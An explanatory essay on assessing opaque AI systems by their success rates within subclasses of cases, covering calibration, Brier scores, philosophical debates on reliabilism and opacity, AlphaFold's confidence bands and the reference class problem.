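# Checking an opaque AI system's predictions by its success rates within subclasses of cases

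## What checking an AI system's record within subclasses involves

To check an AI system's record within subclasses, an assessor collects predictions the system has already made, compares each with what turned out to be true, and sorts the results by kind of case. The share of correct predictions within a kind is then a guide to how far to trust the system's next prediction of that kind. The method matters most when nobody can follow why the system predicts what it does, because the assessor then has only the results to go by.

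Opaque AI systems include models that estimate a patient's risk of disease, classifiers that label images, and language models that forecast elections or prices. Forecasting systems now have strong overall records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting public events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that a team of professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. These results cover ordinary forecasting questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists other kinds on which the same skill is unproven. One kind is the conditional question, such as what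 happens to crime if a city cuts its police budget. AI systems from about a year earlier did significantly worse on these questions.

### Opacity

Definitions of opacity usually start from the philosophy of computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys had in mind computations so fast and complex that no group of people could reproduce them in practice. Because the definition is relative to a person and a time, a risk model may be opaque to the doctor who uses it and less so to the engineer who built it.

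*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) applies a similar distinction to machine learning. A system is opaque in practice when its users lack the ability to interrogate it, and opaque in principle when there may be no one, including its developers, who can understand it. The paper considers virtually every system that learns from a large dataset opaque in both ways, because training determines parts of the program without anyone necessarily overseeing the process.

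*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) poses a dilemma for Humphreys's definition. If the "elements" are large stages of a computation, they are few enough for a scientist to know their results, so the computation is not opaque. If they are single additions of numbers, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition is more useful for judging predictions because it allows for degrees and concerns a difficulty that users face. An opaque system, then, is one whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose basis for a given output they cannot follow.

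One response to opacity is interpretability, the development of methods that explain a system's outputs by its internal workings. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, recall a well-known success in which a classifier that told wolves from huskies was found to rely on snow in the background of the photograph. They add that leading explanation techniques can be wrong and can disagree with one another, so the explanation itself needs checking. An assessor with no such technique could still have caught the classifier's fault by scoring photographs with and without snow separately, but would first have had to think of snow as a possible factor.

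### Track records and subclasses

A resolved prediction is one whose outcome is known. A system's track record is the set of its past predictions, each compared with its outcome. A subclass is a set of cases picked out by features that people can know before the outcome, and the success rate in a subclass is the share of its resolved predictions that were correct. The features must be knowable beforehand so that people can use the success rate to judge a new prediction. "Questions that ended in a surprise" would no doubt have a low success rate, but nobody can tell in advance whether the next question belongs in that group.

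The following example is invented. An opaque forecaster has made 1,000 yes/no predictions that have since resolved, and 900 were correct.

| Subclass | Resolved predictions | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic indicators | 700 | 665 | 95% |
| Elections | 250 | 220 | 88% |
| Armed conflicts | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The forecaster's overall success rate is 90%, but its rate on armed conflicts is only 30%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Conflicts have little effect on the overall rate because they make up only a twentieth of the record. The overall rate would have been 88.5% if the forecaster had got every conflict question wrong, and 93.5% if it had got every one right. The overall rate also depends on the mix of questions. With the same three success rates but equal numbers of each kind of question, it would fall to 71%.

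Real records are uneven too, though the weak subclasses are different ones. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) tested several language models on 150 prediction-market questions, 25 in each of six categories, all about events after the models' training data ended. Without access to news, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 21 of the geopolitics questions correctly (84%) and 13 of the sports questions (52%). Its rate over all six categories works out at about 63%, roughly 21 points below its geopolitics rate and 11 above its sports rate. The category rates are rough because each rests on only 25 questions, and the models are no longer current. The result is therefore better evidence that such gaps occur than of where they are today.

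### The basic inference

Let K be a subclass, n the number of resolved predictions in it, and k the number of those that were correct. The argument from the record to a new prediction has four steps, each of which needs an assumption.

1. The system was right in k of n past cases of kind K. This assumes that the record is sound: the system made its predictions without access to the outcomes, nobody dropped the embarrassing ones, and someone judged the outcomes correctly.
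2. The system is therefore right in about k/n of cases of kind K generally, including those still to come. This assumes that the past cases are numerous enough and resemble the future ones.
3. The new case is of kind K. This assumes that the user can establish membership now, before the outcome, and by the same rule that sorted the old cases.
4. The new prediction therefore deserves confidence of about k/n. This assumes that the user knows nothing further about the case that would place it in a narrower class with a different success rate.

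The argument supports about 88% confidence in the invented forecaster's prediction on an election question. Because the argument is inductive, the prediction can be wrong even if every premise is true. With these numbers, that should happen about one time in eight.

Step 2 has the strongest statistical support, under conditions that Grote and colleagues describe. If someone draws test cases at random from a fixed population and scores a finished system on them, the success rate is an unbiased estimate of the system's accuracy on future cases from that population. A large gap between the two becomes less likely as the sample grows. This guarantee doesn't cover cases from a different population, and it fails if the developers used the test cases to choose the system, because the estimate then tends to be too high. The guarantee also applies to the sampling procedure rather than to any particular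 sample, so an unlucky draw can still mislead, though this should be rare with a large sample.

In step 4, it can be hard to choose which success rate to apply, because every case belongs to many classes and the system's rate may differ between them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For example, a question about whether a government will fall during a civil war could count as an election question, where the invented forecaster's success rate is 88%, or as a conflict question, where it is 30%.

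The word "deserves" is also open to dispute, as some philosophers deny that a good record alone can justify belief in a prediction. Even those who think it can need not judge a case by k/n alone. Grote and colleagues note that a doctor or a judge who consults a model will usually have other evidence and a preliminary view. Such a person can use the success rate to decide how much to rely on the model's output, but not to work out how to combine that output with the other evidence and their own view.

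### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

So far each prediction has been either right or wrong. Many systems instead give a probability, which can be good in more than one way.

Accuracy is the share of yes/no predictions that match the outcome. To compute it for a system that gives probabilities, an assessor reads anything above 50% as a yes, which discards information about the system's confidence. Li, Li and Cong (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* that forecasts of 55% and 95% for the same event both count as a yes.

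Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) defines a forecaster as perfectly calibrated if, for every probability v it states, the event happens in a fraction v of the cases given that probability. For example, if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, rain falls on 60% of the days it gives a 60% chance of rain. Expected calibration error, a common measure of the shortfall, groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and frequency across the groups, weighted by group size.

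The Brier score is the mean squared error of the stated probabilities. For N predictions, with pᵢ the probability given to a yes and oᵢ equal to 1 if the outcome was yes and 0 if it was no,

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The measures can differ, as an example with three forecasters and 40 questions shows. Of the 40 questions, 28 resolve yes. Forecaster A gives 70% every time, and forecaster B gives 95% every time. Forecaster C gives 90% on 30 questions, of which 27 resolve yes, and 10% on the other ten, of which one resolves yes. A's score is (28 × 0.3² + 12 × 0.7²)/40 = 0.21, and the other scores are calculated the same way.

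| Forecaster | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 70% on everything | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| B: 95% on everything | 70% | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| C: 90% or 10% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |

A and B have the same accuracy, but B has a worse Brier score because it is overconfident. A and C are both perfectly calibrated, but A is almost useless because it gives the same answer to every question. Anyone who knew that 70% of such questions resolve yes could do as well without reading them. Gopalan and Hu make the general point that a predictor that always states the average is perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone cannot show that a forecaster is informative. Two calibrated forecasters may also give different probabilities for the same event, such as 60% and 30%, because each is right on average over a different set of days.

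The meteorologist Allan Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, which Li and colleagues use, keeps these properties apart:

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is the credit for sorting questions into groups with different shares of yes outcomes. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. If a share q of them are yes, it equals q(1 − q), which in the example is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for A, B and C. A has no penalty and no credit, B has a penalty of 0.0625, and C has a credit of 0.12.

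In practice, A is hard to beat. Li and colleagues asked six language models for probabilities on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search tools and no context beyond the question. On the later half of the questions, a constant forecast of the observed share of yes outcomes scored 0.216, where lower is better. Four of Anthropic's Claude models did only slightly better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192. Systems that can search for news would probably do better.

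The uncertainty term also makes scores harder to compare between subclasses. If 5% of the questions in one subclass resolve yes and 50% in another, an uninformative forecaster like A scores about 0.05 in the first and 0.25 in the second. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) makes the related point that Brier scores from question sets of different difficulty are not directly comparable. An assessor should therefore compare a system's score in a subclass with the score of the constant forecast for that subclass.

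Errors in how forecasts are recorded or scored can look like errors in the forecasts. In Karkar and Chopra's results, GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of geopolitics questions and had a Brier score of 0.40, which suggests terrible calibration. But if every probability had agreed with its answer (at least 50% for a yes, at most 50% for a no), the score could not have been that high. Each correct answer would have had a squared error of at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not have exceeded 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 = 0.34. Some of the recorded probabilities must have contradicted their answers. The most likely explanation is that the prompt asked for a "confidence" and the scoring treated confidence in a "no" as the probability of a yes.

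### Calibrated overall, wrong in a subclass

An assessor who computes these measures only for the whole record will miss the problem in the 1,000-prediction example. Suppose the invented forecaster had attached 90% confidence to every prediction. It was right 90% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated overall, with a respectable Brier score of 0.09. On armed conflicts alone, it would be right only 30% of the time despite its 90% confidence, and its Brier score would be 0.57. Gopalan and Hu describe a similar problem in medicine, where a predictor of disease risk is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to noticeably affect the overall result.

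A change of system can have the same effect. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6, the overall score in Li and colleagues' study moved only from 0.183 to 0.192. The geopolitics score went from 0.102 to 0.229, and geopolitics went from being one of the earlier model's best categories to being the later model's worst. There were only 34 geopolitics questions, so some of the change may be luck. Still, a user who had relied on the earlier model for geopolitics would have learned little from the overall scores about whether to rely on the later one.

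### The order of the work

The assessor first chooses the subclasses, preferably before seeing any results, since anyone who searches a finished record for subclasses with poor results will find some by chance. The assessor then collects predictions and outcomes in a form that can count as evidence, and counts the cases in each subclass, because 665 successes out of 700 give a much more precise estimate of the success rate than 15 out of 50. The next step is to look for clusters of failures within the subclasses that seem reliable. If most of the 35 misses on economic indicators concern countries in a currency crisis, 95% is the wrong figure for the next such country. Finally, the assessor decides whether the record covers each new case. A question about a trade embargo, for example, is not clearly an economic question or a conflict question, and the invented forecaster may never have faced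 one before.

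## Whether a good record is enough to justify belief in a prediction

The last step of the basic inference goes from a success rate to a degree of confidence in a new prediction. Philosophers disagree about whether success alone can support that step. Those who think so generally start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs.

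### Process reliabilism

Alvin Goldman gave the view its standard form in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). On his account, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Seeing a nearby object in good light usually produces true beliefs, unlike wishful thinking. The believer does not have to know how the process works. Most people cannot explain how their eyes work, but their beliefs about what is in front of them are still justified. Philosophers call this theory externalist because the believer can be unaware of the facts that justify a belief.

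If Goldman is right, opacity does not in itself prevent justified belief. When a person adopts an AI system's predictions as beliefs, the process that produces those beliefs includes both the system and the person's policy for accepting its output. Someone who accepts every prediction from the invented forecaster of the previous section will be right 90% of the time. Someone who accepts only its predictions on economic indicators will be right 95% of the time, and someone who accepts only those about armed conflicts will be right 30% of the time and gain no justified beliefs from it. One person could be described as following several of these processes, and it is hard to say which should count. This is known as the generality problem, and it arises again when choosing a subclass.

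Laurence BonJour (1980) objected to reliabilism with the example of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such a power is possible. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was unjustified because, from Norman's point of view, it was no better than a hunch. A doctor who follows a reliable model without knowing its past results is in much the same position, but one who has seen the results has the kind of reason that Norman lacked. Reliabilists can therefore treat a good record as evidence that their condition for justification is met, and BonJour can treat it as a reason that the believer possesses. The remaining dispute is about how good a reason it is.

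### Computational reliabilism

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, adapts Goldman's view to algorithms and contrasts it with the demand for transparency. Under that demand, a person is justified in believing an output only if someone has shown how the algorithm reached it and the person has reason to think the algorithm actually reached it that way. Under Durán's computational reliabilism, a person is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from sources external to the algorithm, which he calls reliability indicators.

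He sorts these indicators into three types. The first, technical performance, includes accuracy, error rates, tolerance of new kinds of data, and which methods have worked before. The second, scientific practice, includes the expertise of the people who build and run the algorithm, and how well its categories fit established knowledge. The third is social, and covers how a research community debates the outputs, repeats the work and runs further tests.

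Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical papers and data for new uses of existing drugs. It identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers then warned that the drug could weaken the body's response to viruses, which would be dangerous for patients whose immune systems were already weak. The team behind the proposal accepted that the recommendation should exclude these patients. The researchers had identified this subclass from knowledge of how the drug acts in the body, without waiting for a long record of outcomes.

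Durán also writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He means that it is a propensity, which depends on what the algorithm would usually do over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that never arise. A record can misrepresent this propensity, since a forecaster may be right ten times out of ten by luck and a good one may have a bad month. But a record is still evidence of reliability, as a run of tosses is evidence of a coin's bias. Durán thinks that the choice between defining reliability as a frequency and as a propensity makes no difference to his argument.

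His real disagreement with anyone who relies on records alone is that he considers good performance necessary for justification but insufficient without the other two types of indicator. He largely concedes a practical weakness in this account, which is that the indicators can conflict and he offers no way to rank or weigh them. An assessor with a strong test result, a doubtful fit with theory and a divided research community cannot work out from the account how confident to be in the next output, whereas a success rate would at least give her a figure to start from.

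Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. By his account, it did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local clinicians. Clinicians can be wrong, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a record of how often the system was right. But it does suggest that sorting cases by hospital can be worthwhile.

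### The face classifier

Durán uses the example of a neural network to show that accuracy is not enough. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained the network in 2016 to sort ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Of their more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police.

Durán reports that the network was right about 95% of the time, but the figure behind this, 0.954, is the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false ones at every possible threshold. If someone picked one photograph at random from each group, the network would give the "criminal" one the higher score in about 95% of such pairs. The share of photographs that the network classifies correctly is a different quantity, which also depends on where its users set the threshold. For comparison, a program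 that always answered "non-criminal" would have been right about 60% of the time.

As a further check, Wu and Zhang gave the photographs random labels and retrained the network. Its average accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve, which suggests that the network had not simply memorised the photographs. The check cannot show what the network had used to tell the photographs apart when the labels were real. It could have been any difference between the two collections of pictures.

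Durán argues that Wu and Zhang are not justified in believing that someone is a criminal based on facial traits alone, however accurate their network is. Criminality is a social category that depends on laws and circumstances, and the network was not connected to what researchers know about crime. He adds that developers can manufacture accuracy through their choice of data and settings, and that Ptolemy's model of the heavens predicted well but was wrong about how planets move.

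These objections are not equally strong. If developers have manufactured the accuracy, the record is bad, and a test on new photographs would probably expose it. Durán himself doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set. The comparison with Ptolemy supports the use of records. An astronomer with Ptolemy's tables was justified in expecting to find Mars roughly where they placed it, although he was wrong about why it was there. Similarly, if the network had stayed accurate on new photographs from many places, that would have been some reason to believe that a person it picked out had a conviction, but no reason to accept the "law of normality for faces of non-criminals" that Wu and Zhang announced.

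Even a belief that a flagged person has a conviction would be more or less justified depending on how common convictions are among the people tested. Suppose the network flags 90% of people with convictions and 10% of people without (invented figures). Among 730 photographs of people with convictions and 1,120 of people without, it would flag 769, and 657 of these flags (85%) would be correct. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them with convictions, it would flag 1,080 people and be right about 90 (8%). The face classifier therefore fails by the ordinary standards for a record, because its test cases did not resemble the cases in which anyone would want to use it. Knowledge of the subject still helps, since an assessor who knows something about crime will be quicker to suspect that the photographs differ in some incidental way.

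### Duede's case against bare success

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) asks what entitles scientists to rely on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He believes that they are entitled to, but denies that the entitlement can come from "brute inductive" considerations, by which he means past success alone.

He discusses the record of deep learning as a whole only briefly. Nobody knows how many attempts to train a good model have failed, and other models' failures should not count against the model being checked. His argument about a single model's record is longer and can be set out in six steps.

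1. A model that does well on a large random sample of unseen cases, from the same source as its training data, has an excellent track record.
2. Scientists then use the model on other data, and they do not yet understand the conditions under which such models carry over well.
3. Training can produce many models that score equally well in tests but behave differently in use, a problem called underspecification.
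4. Real data often have fat tails, which means that extreme or unusual cases are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. The possible varieties of such cases far outnumber those in any test set.
5. Scientists would normally settle these worries by examining whether a model represents its subject properly, but they cannot do this with an opaque model.
6. Good test results alone therefore cannot justify the belief that the model is reliable.

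Steps 2 and 3 depend on a gap between the test cases and the cases in which people use the model. An assessor can close much of this gap by collecting the record from actual use, for one fixed version of the model. If two models have the same test score but one does better on X-rays from a certain hospital, the results from that hospital will show whether the model installed there is the better one. Duede discusses test sets and does not consider records from actual use.

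The fourth step is a weaker objection to a success rate than it may appear. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so the success rate is an average of ones and zeros, however extreme the inputs are. With a random sample of n independent cases, the standard error of that average is at most 1/(2√n), or about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 cases. Fat tails still affect how much harm the failures do, and a failure may be too rare to have appeared in the record yet. Sorting the cases into subclasses does not remove this problem, because the members of a subclass may have nothing in common except the features that define it.

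Duede's treatment of scientific instruments bears on step 5. Astronomers in the seventeenth century did not understand how their lenses magnified, and alchemists used litmus to detect acids for centuries before anyone knew about pH. Duede thinks people can be justified in relying on such opaque instruments once careful tests have established the limits and conditions within which they work consistently. He does not extend this to deep learning, because a physical process connects a thermometer with the temperature, while a neural network's output comes from a mathematical function it learned.

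If mercury has expanded steadily from 20 to 30 degrees, nobody needs a separate test at 25, but a learned function offers no such assurance about cases that lie between the tested ones. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, gives the example of a small, brightly coloured patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed. Anyone could print it out and place it in a scene, and image classifiers would then label the scene a toaster, almost regardless of the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects in view. An assessor with thousands of correctly labelled photographs, sorted by the kind of object in them, would have had no warning of this.

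Even so, the alchemist had no theory of litmus. He had a record that covered varied conditions, and some reason to think that tomorrow's acids would be like today's. I think this limits what Duede has shown. His argument shows that we can't infer reliability in every use from a good test score. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that a particular model is right on about 88% of the election questions people ask it. Justifying that claim does take more than the count, but the additional knowledge can be about where the questions come from and whether that is likely to change, rather than about how the model works inside.

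### Testing a model as one would test a drug

In medicine, the best-known defence of opaque systems is Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). London points out that doctors already rely on treatments that nobody fully understands. He describes medical knowledge as often "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque", meaning that it links a drug with a benefit without much theory and often without a known mechanism. Randomised controlled trials still establish that the drugs work. Researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, so a large difference in outcomes is unlikely to have any cause other than the treatment. Since opaque models share these three features, London suggests that doctors can rely on them on similar grounds.

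Researchers have already run trials of this kind. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, describe a Swedish study of breast cancer screening that randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their scans read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. Initial results showed similar cancer detection rates in the two groups and much less work for staff in the AI group. The trial is good evidence about this way of organising screening in that population, but weaker evidence about the system's own predictions, because it measured the reader and the system together, and an overall average can hide a kind of scan on which the system does badly.

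Ratti and Zuchowski accept only a weakened form of the analogy with drugs. They argue that the three shared features do not imply that trials will work. Trials have worked for drugs despite those features, which makes it likely but not certain that something similar will work for models. They also list errors typical of machine learning that a test may miss. A classifier may rely on a shortcut, such as a non-medical mark that happens to appear on the scans of sick patients. A model that recognises COVID-19 by its early symptoms may get worse as the virus mutates. Developers may also keep retraining a model after the trial, whereas the molecule in a pill stays the same.

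Drawing on work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman, Ratti and Zuchowski describe drug development as a gradual search for the doses, timing, patients and outcomes for which a drug does more good than harm, and for the limits beyond which it stops being useful. "This drug works" is shorthand for a long list of conditions, and a doctor has to judge whether her patient meets them. Ratti and Zuchowski propose a similar list for a model, covering its intended users, equipment, input data, measures of performance and purpose. On this reading, the analogy gives much more support to relying on a model within tested subclasses than to certifying it as accurate in general.

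Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion through computational reliabilism. They argue, for example, that medical staff are justified in trusting the chemotherapy doses an opaque system calculates if its algorithm is reliable. In their view, evidence of reliability can come from comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, checks that the results do not depend on quirks of the model, the algorithm's history of success and failure, and expert judgement. Their formal definition, however, only requires that the next results be more likely to be trustworthy than if the earlier ones had come from an unreliable process by luck. A hospital would want to know how much more likely, and for which cancers and doses.

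They also distinguish believing a prediction from deciding how to act on it. Suppose an algorithm detects an increased risk that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction and defend their choice on grounds of safety. A success rate helps them estimate the risk, but even a precise one doesn't determine how to weigh an untreated infection against an unnecessary treatment.

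### Whether someone has to answer for the system

Koskinen raises a different problem, which would remain even if a system's results were excellent. Scientists constantly depend on work they cannot check themselves. On a view she considers widely accepted, this is reasonable only because they can trust the people who did the work. Trust in this sense is more than the reliance a climber places on a rope, because it can be betrayed, and only someone responsible for their actions can betray it. Training, peer review and shared procedures keep such trust from being blind.

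This account covers instruments as long as somebody understands them. An astronomer who cannot explain her telescope can trust the engineers who built it, so relying on the telescope is ultimately a way of trusting people. Koskinen argues that the account does not extend to AI systems. Their workings are too complex for anyone to follow, including the developers, so she concludes that nobody can take full and informed responsibility for them. Nor, in her view, can the systems take responsibility themselves, because they are not the right kind of agents. She accepts that scientists come to rely on such systems through testing and validation, but she denies that this reliance amounts to the trust that collaborative science needs.

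Duede makes a parallel argument about experts. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician vouches for it, but this is acceptable only because someone has the proof. If nobody can evaluate a model's reasons, nothing corresponds to that proof. This argument counts less against relying on a model for predictions than for theorems. The justification for a theorem has to come entirely from its proof because no later event will show whether the mathematician was right, but anybody can compare an election forecast with the result.

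Ortmann replies to Koskinen in *Of opaque oracles* that scientists need good empirical evidence that an opaque system is reliable in a given context, and need to be able to trust the researchers who gathered it. They do not need to rely on anyone understanding the system. Ortmann's counterexample is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence.

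On this reply, we trust the people who tested the system rather than the people who built it. That seems right for belief in a prediction. An evaluator can understand every part of a test, explain it to others and take the blame if it was careless, even if she doesn't understand the system. Koskinen's worry about value judgements is harder to answer this way. A classifier may in effect treat missing a tumour as worse than raising a false alarm, or the reverse. Testers can measure how often each error occurs, but someone still has to decide which balance is acceptable.

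In a reply to Uwe Peters, Koskinen denied both that developers can be responsible for an opaque system's processing and that techniques for explaining AI can supply publicly available reasons for its outputs. Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that both are possible. He adds that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even in research without AI, so demanding full transparency may hold AI to an unusually high standard.

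### AlphaFold2's confidence scores

AlphaFold2 is a good test of Ortmann's phrase "in a given context" because it sorts its own predictions by confidence. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues. AlphaFold2 gives each residue a score from 0 to 100, the pLDDT, which estimates how closely the predicted structure around that residue would agree with an experimental one. Scores above 90 count as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as confident, 50 to 70 as low and below 50 as very low.

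AlphaFold's confidence score comes with its prediction, so a user knows which score band a residue belongs to before anyone has done an experiment. The bands are therefore subclasses that researchers can check separately. Terwilliger and colleagues did so in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024) by comparing predicted positions with experimentally determined structures.

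| Confidence score | Median error (ångströms) | Share of residues more than 2 ångströms off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

The scores in the table are informative, since the share of large errors rises from a tenth in the top band to about three quarters in the bottom one. But "very high confidence" should not be read as "correct". A biologist who wants to know the general shape of a protein can probably tolerate one residue in ten being 2 ångströms out, but that may be too inaccurate for a chemist who is fitting a drug molecule into a small pocket.

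The number of predictions in each confidence band also matters. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) that 36% of all residues in human proteins had very high confidence, and that 58% had a score above 70. The remaining 42% fell into the two lower bands. Many of these residues are in stretches of protein with no fixed structure, so a low score may reflect the protein rather than a failure of the system. A single success rate for all human proteins would combine these very different groups.

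What the bands can support is limited in two ways. The score is local, so two parts of a protein can each score high while their relative positions are wrong. The check also depends on proteins whose structures researchers have managed to determine by experiment, and these may differ from the rest. Zakharova (2024) notes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that people use most of AlphaFold's predictions without testing them, for example in the early stages of drug discovery, where experiments come much later.

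Zakharova uses AlphaFold to set up a trilemma, three plausible claims that cannot all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge; predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless scientists can derive them from established principles; and scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. Zakharova keeps the first two claims and rejects the third. A user who only wants to know how far to rely on the prediction for a residue with a score of 95 does not need to resolve the trilemma, because a belief can be well supported without counting as scientific knowledge.

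Song (2026) thinks AlphaFold's reliability depends both on whether its predictions match the facts and on how the system and its predictions are connected to other scientific results and to research communities. This is close to Durán's social indicators. It is a fair description of how biologists came to accept AlphaFold, but their acceptance would have been hard to defend if the predicted structures had not kept agreeing with experiments.

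### Looking inside or testing behaviour

The other response to opacity is to avoid it. In a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, Cynthia Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. She distinguishes these models, such as a short list of rules that people can follow, from explanations that a second program adds to an opaque model. An added explanation will sometimes be wrong about what the model is doing, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially where the data consist of meaningful features such as age or blood pressure.

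Durán and Jongsma object that transparency does not remove the need for justification. If a program produces a diagram of how an opaque model works, the user needs a reason to believe the diagram, and the program that drew it may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to explanations added afterwards, and Rudin would agree with much of it, but it does not apply to a list of rules that a doctor can read and follow by hand. Their only argument against such models is that insisting on them might defeat the purpose of using AI. This may be true for images or protein structures, where nobody has found a short list of rules that works, but it has to be shown for each task. Durán and Jongsma are also not entirely consistent about transparency. They present computational reliabilism as a way to do without it, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

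In *Trust in AI* (2022), Max Shen argues, against Rudin, that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that people need to be able to run a model at will and see what it does. He proposes replacing explanations with "behavior certificates", which collect evidence about how a model will behave, including tests on unfamiliar kinds of data and, where available, mathematical proofs. A model's record within a subclass of cases could form part of such a certificate. Shen's argument is attractive because a model's errors harm users whatever their internal cause, and a model that is easy to understand can still be wrong.

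Explanation tools and success rates can both help to detect shortcuts. Ratti and Zuchowski note that explanation tools can reveal when a classifier has relied on parts of an image that have nothing to do with the disease, even if the tools cannot show that a model works. Without such a tool, hospitals usually discover a shortcut only when the model starts to make mistakes. Once somebody suspects that a classifier relies on a particular mark, comparing its success rates on images with and without the mark can show whether it does, as with the snow in the photographs of wolves and huskies. The explanation does not have to be trustworthy. A tool that raised three false suspicions for every true one would still be worth using, because the comparison would show which were true.

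The harder case for Shen is a model whose use would remove the reason its predictions are right. Durán recalls a neural network that predicted the risk from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This was statistically accurate because hospitals gave those patients more intensive care, so the model's success rate for them would have looked good. But if a hospital had used the low scores to send such patients home, it would have ended the care that made the scores correct. A doctor who could read the rule "asthma lowers the risk" would have objected immediately, whereas an assessor with only the record would have had to ask what treatment the patients had received, or run a trial in which some asthmatic patients went without the extra care.

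## Choosing the subclass that a new case belongs to

Even if a good record can justify belief in a prediction, the user still has to decide which part of the record to apply. Suppose 150 of the invented forecaster's 250 election questions were about national elections and 100 were about local ones. It was right about 141 of the national elections (94%) and 79 of the local ones (79%). The user then asks it who will win a local election.

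| Class containing the new question | Resolved predictions | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Elections | 250 | 220 | 88% |
| Local elections | 100 | 79 | 79% |

The same record therefore supports three different figures. Someone who uses the 90% figure will expect one wrong answer in ten, but the forecaster has been wrong about local elections twice as often. The election may also belong to subclasses that the table leaves out, such as run-offs, small-town elections or elections without published polls, and the forecaster may have a different success rate for each.

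### The reference class problem and the generality problem

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in the nineteenth century, using the example of John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with tuberculosis. The chance that Smith will live to 61 depends on whether we count him among Englishmen, fifty-year-olds or people with tuberculosis. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class.

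We can't choose the subclass by using everything we know about the case, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) explains. A life insurer who wants to know how likely Alice is to die within a year could consider her age, blood pressure, weight, job, marital status and vaccination history. But too few people will match Alice in every respect to give a death rate. The insurer has to ignore some of these facts, and the estimate depends on which ones.

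In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation, and doctors who sorted women differently might have given her another one. Höltgen argues that every probability depends on such a choice, even in roulette. Most gamblers give each number on the wheel the same chance because they cannot make use of small differences between spins, but in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the results better. If Höltgen is right, there is no single correct class, although some classes are more useful than others.

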